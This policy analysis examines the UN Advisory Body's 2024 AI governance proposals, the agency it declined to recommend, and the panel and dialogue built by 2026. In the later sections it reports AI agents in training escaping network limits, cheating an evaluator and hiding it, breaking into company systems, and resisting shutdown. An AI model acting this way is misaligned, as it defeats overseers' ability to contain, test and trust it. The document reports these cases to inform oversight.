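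| Step | Who could act under the recommendations | What is voluntary or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the danger | The company | Testing is voluntary |
| Tell someone outside | The company | Reporting is voluntary, with no confidential channel |
| Warn other governments | The company or its government, through the dialogue | Sharing is voluntary, and the finding may not count as an incident |
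| Explain the evidence | The scientific panel | The panel has no right to data or to the model |
| Judge the result | Governments, with help from the AI office | No common threshold exists at the start |
| Delay the release or require safeguards | No international body | The power is missing |
| Check that the company complied | No international body | The power is missing |

The system would still be useful when a company acted responsibly. If the company delayed releasing a model and told the panel why, governments could prepare for a competitor's model to have the same ability. They could tighten checks on people who order genetic material, or pass laws on testing before the next model arrived. The recommendations would serve this purpose better than scattered private conversations between a few companies and a few rich governments.

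The seven recommendations would do the least about the kind of company that worries people most, one that is short of money, behind its rivals and tempted to keep quiet about a dangerous model. The scientific panel might learn of the danger only after the model's release, from an outside researcher. If the company had published the model's weights, a warning at that point could help hospitals and police but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

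### The case for light institutions

The UN press release for the final report, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), describes the recommendations as "light institutional mechanisms" that would complement existing efforts and keep pace with AI. Guterres called them "a blueprint to build on existing efforts" in a video message quoted by IISD.

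The members had good practical reasons. They wrote in paragraphs 181 and 182 that states had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation, and that they had considered what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. One small office would cost less than a separate secretariat for each body, and could use the UN's existing arrangements for staff and money. An inspectorate could not operate if governments refused to fund it, whereas a modest panel could begin work soon.

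The members of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI also had a less convincing reason. They had argued in the interim report that governance should be "agile, networked, flexible", like the technology itself. But a fast technology does not necessarily call for a light institution. A fire brigade also has to be fast, and it has the authority to break down a door. In the pathogen example, a network of advisers might agree within a week that the model was dangerous and then spend a year trying to persuade the company.

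The best argument for the design is that governments act on dangers they understand. The members credited the IPCC's reports with giving states a shared body of knowledge and steering climate negotiations towards concrete policies. For AI, they warned that waiting for a threat to emerge might leave no time to respond, and claimed that continued assessments and dialogue "would ensure that the world is not surprised". That is too optimistic, because the panel would have little access. Surprise is also only part of the problem, since the company in the example knows exactly what its model can do and might release it anyway.

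The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* makes a stronger case for networks because it connects them to people who test models. It describes the panel as the source of evidence and the dialogue as the way to turn that evidence into direction for policymakers. It also calls for stronger links with the international network of institutes that evaluate advanced AI. In the pathogen example, such an institute could do what the panel could not, if the company or national law gave it access. The advisory body wanted the institutes' approaches to be consistent, but none of its seven recommendations would give them a formal role in warning other countries.

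### The case that information is not enough

Global Partners Digital compared the final report to a "plug-in" and thought it less ambitious than the interim report. It said the members had moved from first asking which functions governance needed to filling gaps in the existing patchwork one at a time. It feared this would produce "yet another initiative with too little buy-in" to make a difference.

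This criticism fits catastrophic risk well, although Global Partners Digital was mainly concerned with human rights and accountability. In the pathogen example, nobody has the job of stopping the release, which is easier to see by tracing the functions through a single emergency than by listing gaps in representation and coordination.

Global Partners Digital, which did not ask for a powerful inspectorate, worried that even an AI office in New York would centralise too much and leave campaigners with fewer ways to influence decisions than the UN's existing spread of forums. A body with enough secrecy and authority to handle a dangerous biological finding would probably make both problems worse. The critics of the recommendations therefore did not all want the same changes.

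Another commentary, in Asia Times, noted that the advisory body, unlike the IPCC, had prominent industry representatives, who could bring better technical knowledge but also a bias towards commercial interests. The recommendations suit companies in one respect, since none would force a company to do anything. This is weak evidence of industry influence, because few of the members worked for technology companies, and the body's mandate and governments' reluctance are enough to explain the result. The scientific panel would face the same trade-off, since its members might need contacts inside the laboratories to learn anything new.

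Some critics want a binding agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a conditional AI safety treaty, which, unlike a panel or dialogue, could oblige states to control their companies. But a treaty needs states willing to sign it, and in 2024 the advisory body had found few that wanted even a new organisation.

An institution can put pressure on governments without a treaty. The members gave the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its member countries review one another's controls, and a poor review damages a country's reputation. An equivalent for AI might send experts from several countries to examine how well a government supervised its leading laboratories, and publish what they found. The members listed peer pressure among the spurs to accountability, but they did not include peer review in any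 of the seven recommendations. Adding it would have kept the institutions light, and staying silent would have done more damage to the reputation of the government whose company had found the dangerous model.

The recommendations leave all restraint to national governments. They could still help with a danger like the one in the example, because a government can order a company on its own territory to hold back a model but most often lacks the expertise to know when it should. Since so few countries host the leading developers, better evidence for two governments could make a large difference. But if either government decided that its companies could not risk slowing down, the other 191 member states would have only a scientific report to cite and a meeting, perhaps six months later, at which to object.

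## The international AI agency that the report considered and did not recommend

The advisory body's seven recommendations did not include an international AI agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, but its report discussed one just before the conclusion. The members wrote that they did "not currently recommend" such an agency, then listed what it could do, which older institutions it could learn from, and what developments might justify creating it.

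The United Nations' final report discusses an international AI agency in paragraphs 190 to 210 and in a box on lessons from other institutions. Journalists noticed that the report did not recommend one. Dawn (2024) reported the day after the report's release that the proposals stopped short of the IAEA-style body that Guterres had sought. This slightly overstates his position, since he had said only that he would be favourable to the idea.

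### Why the members held back

The members gave two reasons in paragraph 181, both attributed to their consultations: nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement, and member states did not have much appetite for "an expensive new organization".

It is odd for the Advisory Body to complain that nobody had made the case for an agency. Its terms of reference invited it to work out an agency's functions, form and timelines, so it was as well placed as anyone to make the case or show why it failed. It did not describe the arguments it had examined or the evidence that would have changed its view. It also did not say whether it doubted that AI might escape human control or that inspectors would prevent this. A person can hold either doubt without the other. Tests of AI models would help with the first, but only a trial inspection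 would help with the second.

The claim that states had little appetite for an agency is better supported than the claim that it would be expensive. The members had met governments repeatedly, and the United States had publicly called new mechanisms premature. But the members gave no estimate of an agency's cost, and they proposed a global fund that needed up to $1 billion a year. An agency that monitored only the few companies able to train the most advanced models could plausibly cost less than that. Governments with leading AI companies probably objected more to inspections than to the cost.

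If the members had put an inspectorate at the top of their list, the governments that opposed it might have dismissed the scientific panel and the policy dialogue too. The members had to consider that risk, even though they represented no government and were free to recommend things that governments dislike. Some readers would say that this freedom is the point of having such advisers.

### What the agency might do

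In paragraph 209, the members suggested six functions for an agency:

- develop and spread standards and norms for AI safety;
- monitor AI systems that could threaten international peace and security, or cause grave breaches of human rights or humanitarian law;
- receive and investigate reports of incidents and misuse, and report serious breaches;
- verify that countries and others comply with international obligations;
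- coordinate accountability, emergency responses and remedies after safety incidents;
- promote international cooperation on peaceful uses of AI.

An agency's power to investigate incidents would be the biggest step beyond the seven recommendations. In the policy dialogue, a government can choose whether to describe an incident, whereas an agency could send its own staff to find out what happened if a treaty or national law gave them access to the company involved.

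Governments would have had to negotiate obligations on advanced AI before an international agency could check compliance, or at the same time. An inspector at a nuclear plant compares the operator's records with a promise the state has made, but in 2024 no worldwide treaty contained a promise about how companies train or test advanced AI.

In paragraph 195, the members wrote that states might one day need an institution with "enforcement powers", but the list of functions does not include enforcement. If a company were about to release a model that could guide a beginner through making a lethal virus, this agency could investigate and raise the alarm, but nothing on the list would clearly allow it to stop the release. Similarly, the IAEA can report a state that breaks its commitments, but it relies on the Security Council to act.

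### What the members took from older institutions

The members spent most of their discussion on comparisons with existing institutions, although they warned in Box 16 against dwelling on which one suits AI best. They wanted governments to ask which functions AI governance needs and how other institutions perform them.

| Comparison | What the members took from it | Limit the members acknowledged |
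|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons treaties | Limits on access to dual-use chemicals, rules for storage and use, a ban on weapons | None given |
| Rules for biological research | Containment matched to the estimated risk, with some experiments effectively forbidden | None given |
| IAEA | Countries share a technology's benefits in return for guarantees against weapons | AI is not tied to specific materials under state control |
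| CERN | Countries pool money, talent and equipment | AI needs a more distributed approach than particle physics |
| Aviation and shipping organisations | Common safety standards that national authorities apply | Planes and ships are well understood, and their civilian uses are easy to separate from military ones |
| Financial Stability Board and Financial Action Task Force | Warnings about systemic risk, and pressure on countries without a treaty | None given |
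| IPCC | A shared scientific understanding that comes before policy | Unspecified "challenges" |

The nuclear comparison gets the most attention in the report. The members described the IAEA's "grand bargain", in which countries receive help with nuclear energy, medicine and agriculture and promise in return not to use the technology for weapons. The IAEA checks compliance through inspections, and 182 states have signed comprehensive agreements that allow these inspections.

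In paragraph 201 the members explained why they thought the comparison with nuclear energy fails. Nuclear energy depends on well-defined processes and specific materials, and states control much of both. "AI" is a vague term, the technology has an enormous range of uses, and private companies hold many of its most powerful capabilities. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and difficult to hide, while the weaponization of AI "promises to be neither".

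That last point is right about copying a model but less convincing about training the next one, which takes enormous data centres that are expensive and hard to hide. A nuclear-style agency would therefore do badly at controlling models already in circulation, but it might do much better at monitoring the few places where companies could build more dangerous ones.

The nuclear bargain is harder to transfer to AI. Countries that had nuclear technology offered it to countries that wanted it, and inspected them in return. With AI, the countries that most need inspecting already have the technology. An offer of shared computing power might attract Senegal, which has no leading laboratory to inspect, but it would not attract the United States or China. The members suggested in paragraph 205 that a future bargain could include pooled research modelled on CERN. This has the same problem, because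 the leading countries would give more than they received. The United States and China would need another reason to join, such as each wanting to know what the other was building.

The members presented chemical weapons as a precedent for gradual progress, from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 through the Geneva Protocol of 1925 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. That progress took 94 years, and armies used poison gas on a huge scale during the First World War. The comparison is also mainly useful for thinking about misuse. Chemical weapons cannot make plans, so the treaties give little guidance on loss of control.

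Biology is closer to that problem, because a modified organism can spread after its makers have lost track of it. In 1975, scientists agreed on limits for recombinant DNA experiments, which join genetic material from different organisms. They matched containment to the estimated risk, and in effect prohibited some of the most dangerous experiments because they could not guarantee containment. The same rule for AI would require a company to show that its test environment could contain a model before it ran the test. The members did not propose this, but they wrote that AI research might one day need a "red line" like the restrictions on human cloning.

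The 1975 limits show that a worried profession can restrain itself quickly, but scientists and national authorities put them into practice, so they are not evidence that an international agency is necessary. The Biological Weapons Convention is an even weaker model for an agency because it is a treaty with no inspectors, although the members included it in a list of "relevant agencies".

Aviation offers a way to make companies comply without enforcement by the Security Council. The members explained that a plane from New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit because both countries accept the same standards, and that an airline that does not meet them can lose access to foreign airports. Countries could similarly refuse to admit AI products from a country whose safety checks had failed an international audit. Most AI companies would care a lot about losing Europe or India as a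 market. But a sales ban does nothing about a model that is still inside the company. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during training and evaluation, when there was no product on sale to ban.

Several of these institutions came after a disaster. The United Nations followed the Second World War, the Geneva Protocol followed the gas attacks of the First, and the G20 countries created the Financial Stability Board in 2009 in response to a banking crisis. The members themselves mentioned the world wars as an example of how danger leads governments to create institutions. That example is worrying because an AI agency created only after the kind of event it is meant to prevent may come too late.

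### When governments should reconsider

The members saw this problem. In paragraph 206 they warned that AI systems are so fast, autonomous and opaque that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge. In paragraph 207 they named three developments that could justify a move towards an agency:

- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that people cannot control or contain;
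- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, a company or a state;
- signs that AI systems have qualities suggesting the emergence of "superintelligence", which the members said was not present in the systems of 2024.

In paragraph 208, "Governing AI for Humanity" advises setting up "a watching brief", with distinguished experts monitoring future developments, as a reasonable first step.

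The members did not explain how to measure any of the three thresholds. The "prospect" of uncontrollable AI could mean a theoretical paper, a worrying test result or a finished system that a company is about to switch on. Nor did they name anyone to decide whether AI had crossed a threshold, or specify what would happen next. They wrote only that it "might become necessary for Member States to consider" a stronger institution (paragraph 195). A government that wanted to delay could dispute the evidence, then the meaning of the threshold, and then whether it was time to consider a stronger institution.

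Other proposals are more exact. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, the 2025 paper that recommends a conditional treaty, proposes a threshold for the computing power used in training. Above it, a developer would need to pass audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. The threshold is crude, because better methods let developers get the same ability from less computing power, and the treaty's parties would have to keep lowering it. But an inspector can check it, which nobody can do with "qualities that suggest the emergence of superintelligence".

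The thresholds also make little allowance for the time it takes to build an institution. The members proposed the scientific panel in September 2024. According to UNRIC's *Library Backgrounder Artificial Intelligence*, a list of documents from the UN's information centre for western Europe, the General Assembly set up the panel in August 2025 and appointed its experts in February 2026. The panel presented its first report that July, 22 months after the proposal, even though it has no powers that anyone had reason to fear. An agency with inspectors would almost certainly take longer. If governments waited until a company was about to build an uncontrollable system and then negotiated for four years, the system would already exist for most of that time.

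The first threshold refers to a "prospect", which gives governments some lead time if they take that word seriously. The other two give them less. An untraceable system, for example, is already beyond their control once someone has deployed it.

Even the plan to keep the idea of an agency under review is a little careless. The members suggested that the scientific panel commission research on an agency as part of its quarterly digests, but their own first recommendation had reserved those digests for ways AI could help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals. A question about uncontrollable AI would have fitted much better in the panel's ad hoc reports on new risks.

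The members had reasonable grounds for caution. Nobody in 2024 knew exactly what an AI inspector should inspect, and a treaty based on that year's technology might have locked in the wrong rules. Exact thresholds can also go out of date quickly. But the members did not recommend that governments prepare for an agency without yet creating one. Governments could have asked experts to draft its founding treaty, test inspection methods with willing companies and train a small group of inspectors, so that it could open within months of a decision. This preparation would have cost little and would have addressed the members' own warning about responding too late.

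### The arguments for an agency

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton and one of the advisory body's 39 members, has since argued publicly for an agency. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) called for a blueprint for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It appeared on 6 July 2026, as governments met in Geneva for the first session of the policy dialogue. Hall's co-author Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, was also involved in the advisory body's work but is not on its list of members.

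They argued that AI is advancing faster than legislatures and regulators can respond, and that national rules cannot keep up with companies and models that operate everywhere. They also complained that leading companies ask for trust while resisting outside scrutiny and liability. Finally, they worried that AI would widen the gap between countries that shape the technology and those that only receive it. The article describes the panel, the dialogue and the UN's technology office as the beginning of a process. This is consistent with the 2024 advice, although Hall evidently no longer thought it was enough to watch.

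The agency they want would have weaker powers than the one in paragraph 195. It would maintain evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments set up regulators, and offer a trusted channel for sharing information about the most dangerous risks. It would not license every model, and they did not ask for it to have enforcement powers. Much of this overlaps with the panel, the standards exchange and the capacity network that the advisory body had already recommended, but the trusted channel would be new.

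Because the great powers were reluctant, Chesterman and Hall also suggested that a coalition of committed states could start without a universal treaty. They named Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states among the candidates. They wrote that the United States and China would be indispensable in the long run but should not be able to hold up the process at the start. Such a coalition could agree on tests and refuse products that failed them, as countries do with aircraft, but it could not inspect a laboratory in the United States or China without permission.

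*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper, argues for several bodies instead of one. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, while an Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Two more bodies would widen access to AI and carry out safety research. The agency that the advisory body considered would instead combine standards, verification and the promotion of peaceful uses, as the IAEA does. This makes it easier to offer countries help with peaceful uses in return for accepting standards and verification, but an agency that promotes a technology may be slow to condemn it. Separate bodies avoid that conflict but are harder to coordinate.

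*The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026), a commentary in the UN-focused news site PassBlue, argues that a multilateral arrangement would give AI companies a guarantee they could show to customers and governments beyond Washington and London, and would protect them from facing different rules in every country. The article acknowledges that neither the United States nor China wants to open its laboratories. It points out that a nuclear safeguards agreement also looked impossible in 1953, when Washington and Moscow held nearly all nuclear capability, but that the IAEA was operating four years later because both sides came to prefer some visibility into each other's activities.

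This history shows that great powers can change their minds, but it is less encouraging than it seems because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to an agency that would mostly inspect other countries. The IAEA's comprehensive inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency that inspected every country except the two leading ones would miss almost everything it was created to inspect.

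By September 2026 an agency had much more political support than the members had found in 2024. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) counts 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, though several press accounts reported 22 countries. The leaders included those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

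The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN member states to explore an international institution that could, as Guterres put it when he welcomed the appeal, "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (dpa-AFX, *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*). Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

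Stubb was more flexible about its form. He told Politico, in an interview summarised in Greek in Enikos' *AI*, that he and Støre would prefer something like the IAEA within the UN, but should leave the question open so that nobody rejected the idea only because it carried the UN's name. The appeal did not ask anyone to slow down or pause. It also did not define the capability thresholds, so the leaders, two years later, repeated the vaguest part of the advisory body's reasoning.

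These 22 leaders' signatures weaken the claim that states have no interest in a new body, although agreeing to explore an institution is much easier than paying for one or admitting its inspectors. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Without the United States and China, an agency could not inspect most of the leading companies.

### The arguments against an agency

The United States objects on principle to international authority over AI. The General Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favor of the scientific panel, with only the United States and Paraguay against. According to The Republic, an American newspaper, the US delegate Lauren Lovelace called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies. Since the United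 States opposed even a panel of volunteer scientists, it is unlikely to admit inspectors.

This makes an effective worldwide agency impossible for now, whatever its merits, but it is a weaker guide to what other governments should do. They could design an agency, test its methods on their own companies and invite the United States later. Or they might decide that an agency without the leading developers would create a false sense of safety, and that they should spend the money on national testers instead.

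Secrecy is a harder problem than cost. An inspector who can examine a model closely enough to judge its dangers may also learn how the company built it, or how to use it for an attack. The United States and China would each worry about inspectors passing information to the other. Nuclear inspectors have ways to measure material without learning how to design a bomb. AI inspectors would need similar methods, such as tests that run on the company's own computers and reveal only agreed results, and both governments would have to trust the equipment.

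Other critics prefer lighter arrangements because these can adapt more quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a "simple framework" with a US-led forum that would include governments and independent experts. Chesterman and Hall conceded that this would be better than leaving every country to improvise, but objected that it left out the UN. Unlike a coalition of middle powers, a US-led forum would include the country with the most leading AI companies, but it would also let that country's government write most of the rules.

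Governments can do some of an agency's work through existing bodies. The Security Council, for example, met to discuss AI and international security on 23 September 2026, two days after the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. States can therefore meet when something alarming happens without creating a new organisation, but they need one, or a well-organised network of national institutes, if they want people whose job is to look for dangers before they reach the Council.

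The objections are much stronger against a worldwide agency with enforcement powers than against a blueprint, a confidential channel for dangerous findings, or common tests among willing countries. The advisory body could have recommended any of the last three as a first stage without asking any government to give up control of its companies.

### Red lines and the deadline of 2026

The members thought enforcement would require clear rules. In paragraph 205 they wrote that a global mechanism might eventually become essential "to formalize red lines", meaning agreed prohibitions on particular uses or behaviours of AI. They had already called for such a prohibition on autonomous weapons.

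A narrow prohibition is easier to verify than a general duty to be safe. If states banned companies from letting an AI system copy itself to outside computers without permission, investigators could examine the records after an incident and establish whether the system had done so. A ban on "uncontrollable" AI would be more ambitious but much harder to apply, because people would have to agree in advance that nobody could control a system, possibly before anyone had built it.

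On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, announced a global call for AI red lines at the opening of the General Assembly's high-level week. Three non-profit groups had organised the call, and more than 200 politicians and scientists signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. They asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement and an independent organisation to implement them. The proposed organisation was similar to the agency that the advisory body had declined to recommend a year earlier. Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, another signatory, later became co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel.

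The signatories left the choice of red lines to governments but suggested several, including autonomous weapons, self-replicating AI systems, the use of AI to design biological weapons, mass surveillance, and AI that impersonates people. The broad list brought together people worried about extinction and police surveillance. It also postponed the hardest negotiation, because several governments that might agree to ban AI-designed viruses use AI for surveillance.

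Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, responded within days, telling the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. By early October 2026, less than three months before the 31 December deadline, governments had not reached the agreement that the signatories wanted. To meet the deadline, they would have to negotiate a binding agreement faster than almost any arms control agreement has been negotiated. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal asked governments to explore an institution but proposed no list of prohibitions.

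Governments made some progress on narrower questions. The United States and China had already agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. In December 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution, listed in UNRIC's guide, on the possible risks of building AI into nuclear command and control. Resolutions of this kind do not bind states. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain uses, but only in Europe.

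Companies can draw red lines too. In 2026 the US Department of Defense asked Anthropic to remove contract terms that prohibited fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The dispute led employees at Google and OpenAI to ask for similar limits from their own employers. A company's prohibition lasts only as long as the company can resist its customers, and a competitor can offer the same service without it. An international red line would remove that competitive pressure if the competitor's government also enforced it.

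### Uncontrollable systems in prospect

A good deal of evidence on the first threshold became public in 2026. In its preliminary report in July, the scientific panel found that reliable methods for keeping highly autonomous AI under control were lacking, according to Rudaw, a news outlet in Iraqi Kurdistan. The panel wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and reported that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

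The attack on Hugging Face was more alarming because it affected real companies. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions and communicated between runs that should have stayed separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps. OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, both published reports on the attack in August. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used these reports in its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, released on 21 September.

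In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release on the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had come together in a real system. A misaligned goal is one that conflicts with what people intended. In this case, the goal was to cheat on the test. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's explanation that a misaligned goal is harder to fix than an ordinary mistake because making a system more capable usually reduces mistakes, but can make a system with a bad goal better at achieving it.

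OpenAI's test environment clearly failed to contain the agents, but the threshold is about systems that are "uncontainable", and the panel's experts gave evidence both for and against that description. They wrote that the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, which suggests that a better-run test would have contained the agents. Their more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they are doing. If that is right, stronger containment may work only until the agents understand it.

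The experts defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People did stop these agents, but only after failing to constrain them for weeks. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its probability.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, apparently did not think the question needed more study. He said that an AI that escapes its test environment is too powerful, according to Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*. By that standard, AI had already crossed the threshold, though an engineer who blames a badly configured network could reasonably disagree.

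The members' wording supports Türk's position more than the engineer's. They required only the prospect that someone would develop uncontrollable systems, and a panel of 40 experts has now warned that existing safeguards may not work on more capable agents. That warning meets the requirement on an ordinary reading, though a stricter reader could still ask for a probability, which the panel did not provide.

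### Untraceable systems and signs of superintelligence

Investigators traced the agents in the Hugging Face case to OpenAI, so the case does not meet the threshold for untraceable systems. The two companies also disclosed enough for outsiders to reconstruct much of what happened. But tracing was possible partly because the agents were working inside one company's tests and the company was willing to admit it. An agent running on computers rented under a stolen identity would be far harder to trace.

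The threshold is also unclear about what people should be able to trace. Experts may recognise which company trained a model without knowing who is using it. If an unknown operator is enough, criminals using downloaded models could have met the threshold before the final report appeared. If the members meant a system with no person behind it, the Hugging Face agents came closer in that nobody told them to attack, but they still had an owner who could be held responsible for them.

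Superintelligence is the hardest threshold to apply, because the members did not say how broad an AI's abilities would have to be. A chess program that beats every human is not a sign of superintelligence, since it can do only one thing. The Hugging Face agents showed considerable skill in breaking into computers and coordinating with one another, but this is evidence about cybersecurity rather than every kind of thinking.

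A threshold that relies on experts seeing a system "exhibit" superintelligence could also fail if the system had reason to hide its abilities. The panel warned that AI agents may become better at hiding their activity, and an agent that can conceal cheating might also conceal an ability. There is no public proof that any system has hidden abilities on that scale, but an agency would need tests that do not depend on a model's cooperation.

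### Who decides

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the closest thing to the group of distinguished experts that the members wanted to watch for emerging developments. In September 2026 its experts wrote that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. They did not say whether AI had crossed any of the three thresholds or whether governments should create an agency. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its mandate as being relevant to policy without prescribing it, and the brief on the attack contains no recommendations.

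This division of labour is sensible in principle, because scientists are better at describing a danger than at deciding how much sovereignty a country should give up to reduce it. In practice, the scientists monitoring the risks cannot issue a warning that obliges anyone to respond, and governments have never agreed on what would count as such a warning.

Governments were supposed to share information about incidents at the policy dialogue. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, brought together all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026). OpenAI's agents had been getting around restrictions since May, but the company disclosed the breach only later in July. Around the time of the meeting, Guterres told governments not to wait, UN News reported. The next session is in New York in May 2027, according to Legit.ng's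 *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*, about ten months after the attack.

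## What governments have built from the proposals

By October 2026, two years after the advisory body published its seven recommendations, governments had carried out two of them by setting up a UN scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They had not created a new AI office to support the panel and the dialogue, and the global fund was still a proposal.

### From the compact to a resolution

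Heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the wider Pact for the Future. In it they decided to set up a scientific panel on AI and begin a global dialogue, but left the mandate and working rules of both for later talks. Their language about danger was general enough that a government worried about extinction and one worried about biased hiring software could both agree to it. In a passage that the panel later quoted, they called for action "to identify and mitigate risks and to ensure human oversight of technology".

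In November 2024 the president of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica to lead the talks, according to the Spanish foreign ministry's *Artificial Intelligence*. Diplomats went through at least four drafts. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting four-page resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025.

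Any member state could have asked for a vote. The United States did so that same morning on a different text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and was the only country to vote against it. The official UN meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, contains no American objection to the AI resolution. American diplomats objected strongly six months later, but at the time they may have thought the panel harmless or not yet worth opposing.

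### How the resolution differs from the 2024 design

| Feature | Advisory body's design, 2024 | Resolution, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the panel | 30 to 50 experts | 40 experts |
| Term | Three to five years at first, with a possible extension | Three years for members; a possible decision on the panel's future in the Assembly session that starts in September 2027 |
| Reports | Yearly report, quarterly digests on the development goals, ad hoc reports on new risks | Yearly report, with thematic briefs when the panel thinks them necessary |
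| Policy advice | Scientific information for governments | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
| Military AI | Civilian focus for the AI office | Outside the scope of both the panel and the dialogue |
| Dialogue meetings | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
| Serious incidents | Voluntary sharing at the dialogue | Not mentioned |

Governments kept the proposed panel nearly intact in the negotiations. The panel can decide for itself when a new risk needs a thematic brief, a question the advisory body had left open. But the resolution omits the yearly survey of experts on risk and the quarterly digests, which the advisory body had wanted to use for research on an international AI agency.

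The dialogue lost more of what the advisory body had suggested. Governments agreed to only one meeting a year, giving up the proposed separate session on risks. They put "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI first among seven topics for discussion, but described the purpose of the dialogue as helping AI serve the Sustainable Development Goals and closing digital divides. Governments can still raise an incident, though nothing in the resolution encourages them to.

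The exclusion of military AI became stricter as the talks went on. In the second draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), diplomats only recalled that the compact's commitments applied "in the non-military domain". In the third draft, they added that the resolution did not cover the development or use of AI for military purposes. In the fourth, dated 17 July 2025, they extended the exclusion to the activities of the panel and the dialogue, and the Assembly adopted that wording.

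The same catastrophic risk can arise in both civilian and military systems. The panel could study an AI agent that escaped control on a company's servers, but not the same model escaping control on a defence ministry's network. The advisory body was most definite about autonomous weapons, a subject that neither of the two institutions that came out of its work can take up.

The UN deals with military AI separately. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* describes a report that Guterres submitted on what military AI means for international peace and security, focusing on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Guterres himself questioned this separation at the first dialogue, where he said that AI "does not respect that line" and that the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect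 children from AI harm*).

The ban on prescribing policy is less unusual, since the IPCC follows the same principle. The panel may write that nobody knows how to control a certain kind of system, but it may not tell governments to stop companies from building one.

### The 40 members

Guterres chose his list from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Under the resolution, no more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany.

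None of the advisory body's 39 members is on the panel, so it lacks Jaan Tallinn and Yi Zeng, who had the clearest public records on extinction risk. But the panel's co-chairs have advocated more strongly for addressing extreme risk than the advisory body's co-chairs had. Yoshua Bengio signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, and Maria Ressa announced the 2025 call for AI red lines. The advisory body's co-chairs were a Spanish state secretary and an Alphabet executive, though the executive had also signed the extinction statement.

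Bengio is the member best known for work on extreme risks. Most other members are known for different subjects. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, for example, is an expert on child safety.

The two campaigners work with 38 colleagues on the panel, which is one answer to a sceptic who thinks campaigners are poor judges of how dangerous AI is. Ressa told reporters that the panel was deliberately cautious and required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Britain had asked the members to agree and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements, which would let outsiders check such claims.

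### What governments wanted from the panel

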